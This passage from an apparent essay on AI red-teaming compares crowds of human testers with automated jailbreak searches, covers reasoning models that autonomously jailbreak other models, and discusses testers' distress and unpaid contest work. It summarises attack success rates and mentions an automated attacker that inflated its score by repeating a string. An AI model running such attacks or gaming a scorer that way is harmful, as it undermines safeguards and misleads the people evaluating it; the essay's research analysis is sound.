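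The researchers could compare people with an automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. If each run independently had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. The real improvement would be smaller, because the scenarios where the first run failed are probably harder, but Nasr and colleagues also expect repeated runs to help.

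Individuals did much worse than the group. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Similarly, a few very skilled people accounted for much of what the crowd achieved in Gray Swan's contests.

The contest's success rates per submission are a poor way to compare defences. In 17 of the 30 published pairings of a model with a defence, people succeeded more often with the defence than without it. It would be odd if so many defences made attacks easier. Participants may have reused prompts that had already worked on the undefended version, or different people may have tried each version. (In three other pairings the rate with a defence was 0.0%, so people's perfect record applies to the 29 shared scenarios, or else includes successes too rare to show after rounding.)

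Mulla and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about people and machines. They counted each user's work on each Crucible puzzle as a separate case. Users solved the puzzle in 69.5% of the cases where they used automation, compared with 47.6% of those where they worked by hand. Only about 5% of cases involved any automation.

The number of attempts may explain the difference. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0. Across the platform, about 2% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, a session of eight attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, and a session of 472 almost always would. Automated sessions could therefore succeed more often even if each automated attempt were less likely to succeed than a human one.

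The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation also made manual work look worse. Their first rule labelled any session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who tried a puzzle briefly and gave up usually counted as manual failures. They also counted cases that combined programs with work by hand as automated, and these made up 187 of the 347 automated cases. But puzzle difficulty worked against automation, because people had more reason to write a program for a hard puzzle than for one they could solve in two minutes.

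| | Nasr and colleagues | Mulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Make an agent take a harmful action | Mostly extract secrets or override a chatbot's rules |
| People | All participants counted together | Each user counted separately |
| Machines | One search of up to 800 queries | Any use of automation, with no fixed limit |
| Success by people | 100% | 47.6% |
| Success by machines | 69% | 69.5% |

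The success rates for machines are almost identical, though this is probably a coincidence because the tasks were so different. The studies counted people differently. If Mulla and colleagues had counted all users together, people working by hand would have solved at least 28 of the 30 puzzles and people using automation 29. If Nasr and colleagues had considered only individuals, the search would have beaten two of the three people who attempted every task. The studies therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. For almost every task, a crowd includes someone who can solve it, but a program often does better than one person.

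Reasoning models can also plan attacks without human guidance. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four such models against nine targets, using 70 harmful requests. For 97% of the requests, at least one attacking model got a fully harmful answer from at least one target, although the most resistant target gave such answers to only 3%.

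These comparisons are also getting old. The automated search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and newer models would probably do better. In the 2026 experiment on instructions, a leading commercial model attacked more successfully than the small open model that wrote most of the attacks. Machines may therefore already match a crowd on tasks where a program can check success and attempts are unlimited.

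People will be harder to replace in deciding what to look for and checking what a program has found. Nasr and colleagues saw one automated attacker get a high score by repeating a string many times, which revealed little about the defence, so they verified all the attacks by hand. People exploit faulty scoring too, but a program can do so thousands of times before anyone notices.

### The effect on testers

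Automation doesn't spare people from reading disturbing material, because somebody still has to review the results. The experiment on instructions had no human testers, but the researchers still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they examined the attacks.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that little research existed on how red-teaming affects testers. It drew on studies of content moderators, who review harmful posts for online platforms and some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that moderators see material somebody else has made, while red-teamers have to imagine what a malicious person would want and help the model to create it.

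Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, found signs that red-teaming causes its own kind of distress. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or tested content, and interviewed 22. Some red-teamers described moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values, and could feel worse the more skilled they were at making a model produce harmful material.

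Only nine people in the survey did red teaming, so it can't show how common this is. These nine spent a median of 15 hours a week with harmful content, while most people surveyed spent 30 to 40. All nine had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five used it. One tester found it reassuring to work from a prepared list of prompts, because somebody else had thought of them. Using a list may protect testers, but it also means fewer people are inventing new attacks.

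Kim and colleagues measured distress in 20 people before and after each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express a stereotype about their group. The participants had studied at regional South Korean universities, whose graduates are stereotyped as less able. Distress and negative feelings rose sharply. The average rise in distress was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers usually consider a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, but their own self-esteem didn't change significantly.

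Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and fear about the future. But participants also said the work made them feel more capable and gave them a sense of protecting others. Fourteen wanted more time. The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from the effort or from thinking about discrimination, and might have occurred without a chatbot. Nobody reported lasting distress.

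The researchers had also excluded seven applicants whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma, watched participants for signs of distress and given them a break with a guided meditation. Organizers of an open contest with thousands of anonymous players can't easily do this, but they can warn people, let them choose their subjects and allow them to stop without losing prizes they have already won. Artificial targets have an advantage here, since extracting a hidden string is unlikely to distress anyone.

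### Unpaid work for companies

Kim and colleagues paid each participant $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. Contests usually pay for results. Anthropic paid $55,000 in its 2025 public challenge for an estimated 3,700 hours of work, also about $15 an hour. But all the money went to the four winning individuals or teams, so more than 330 people were paid nothing. On Crucible, 41% of users never solved a puzzle.

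Unpaid testing can be fair. Many early jailbreakers attacked models for fun, and contests can teach skills or lead to a job. Crucible's users got free practice, and nobody had to take part. Unpaid testing is harder to defend when a company uses volunteers for work it would otherwise have to pay for, particularly if that work is distressing. Testers who use their own experience of discrimination to find faults also supply knowledge that the company's staff may lack, and they may find the work more upsetting than other testers would.

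Prizes also don't cover the cost of mental health support. *When Testing AI Tests Us* observes that many red-teamers aren't full-time employees of the companies they help, so they may lack benefits that make mental healthcare affordable. The testers in Zhang and colleagues' survey all had access to professional support, but more than three quarters of the people surveyed were full-time employees. An unpaid contestant may do similar work without any support.

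How testers are paid also affects the quality of testing, as the reused templates of Anthropic's crowdworkers showed. A contest that pays only winners encourages people to concentrate on attacks likely to score. Testers paid by the hour would earn the same even if they explored a difficult subject and found nothing, and they could take a break without losing the chance to earn. But hourly pay would be much more expensive for a large crowd, so companies would probably have to choose between paying a smaller group properly and leaving most of a larger one unpaid.
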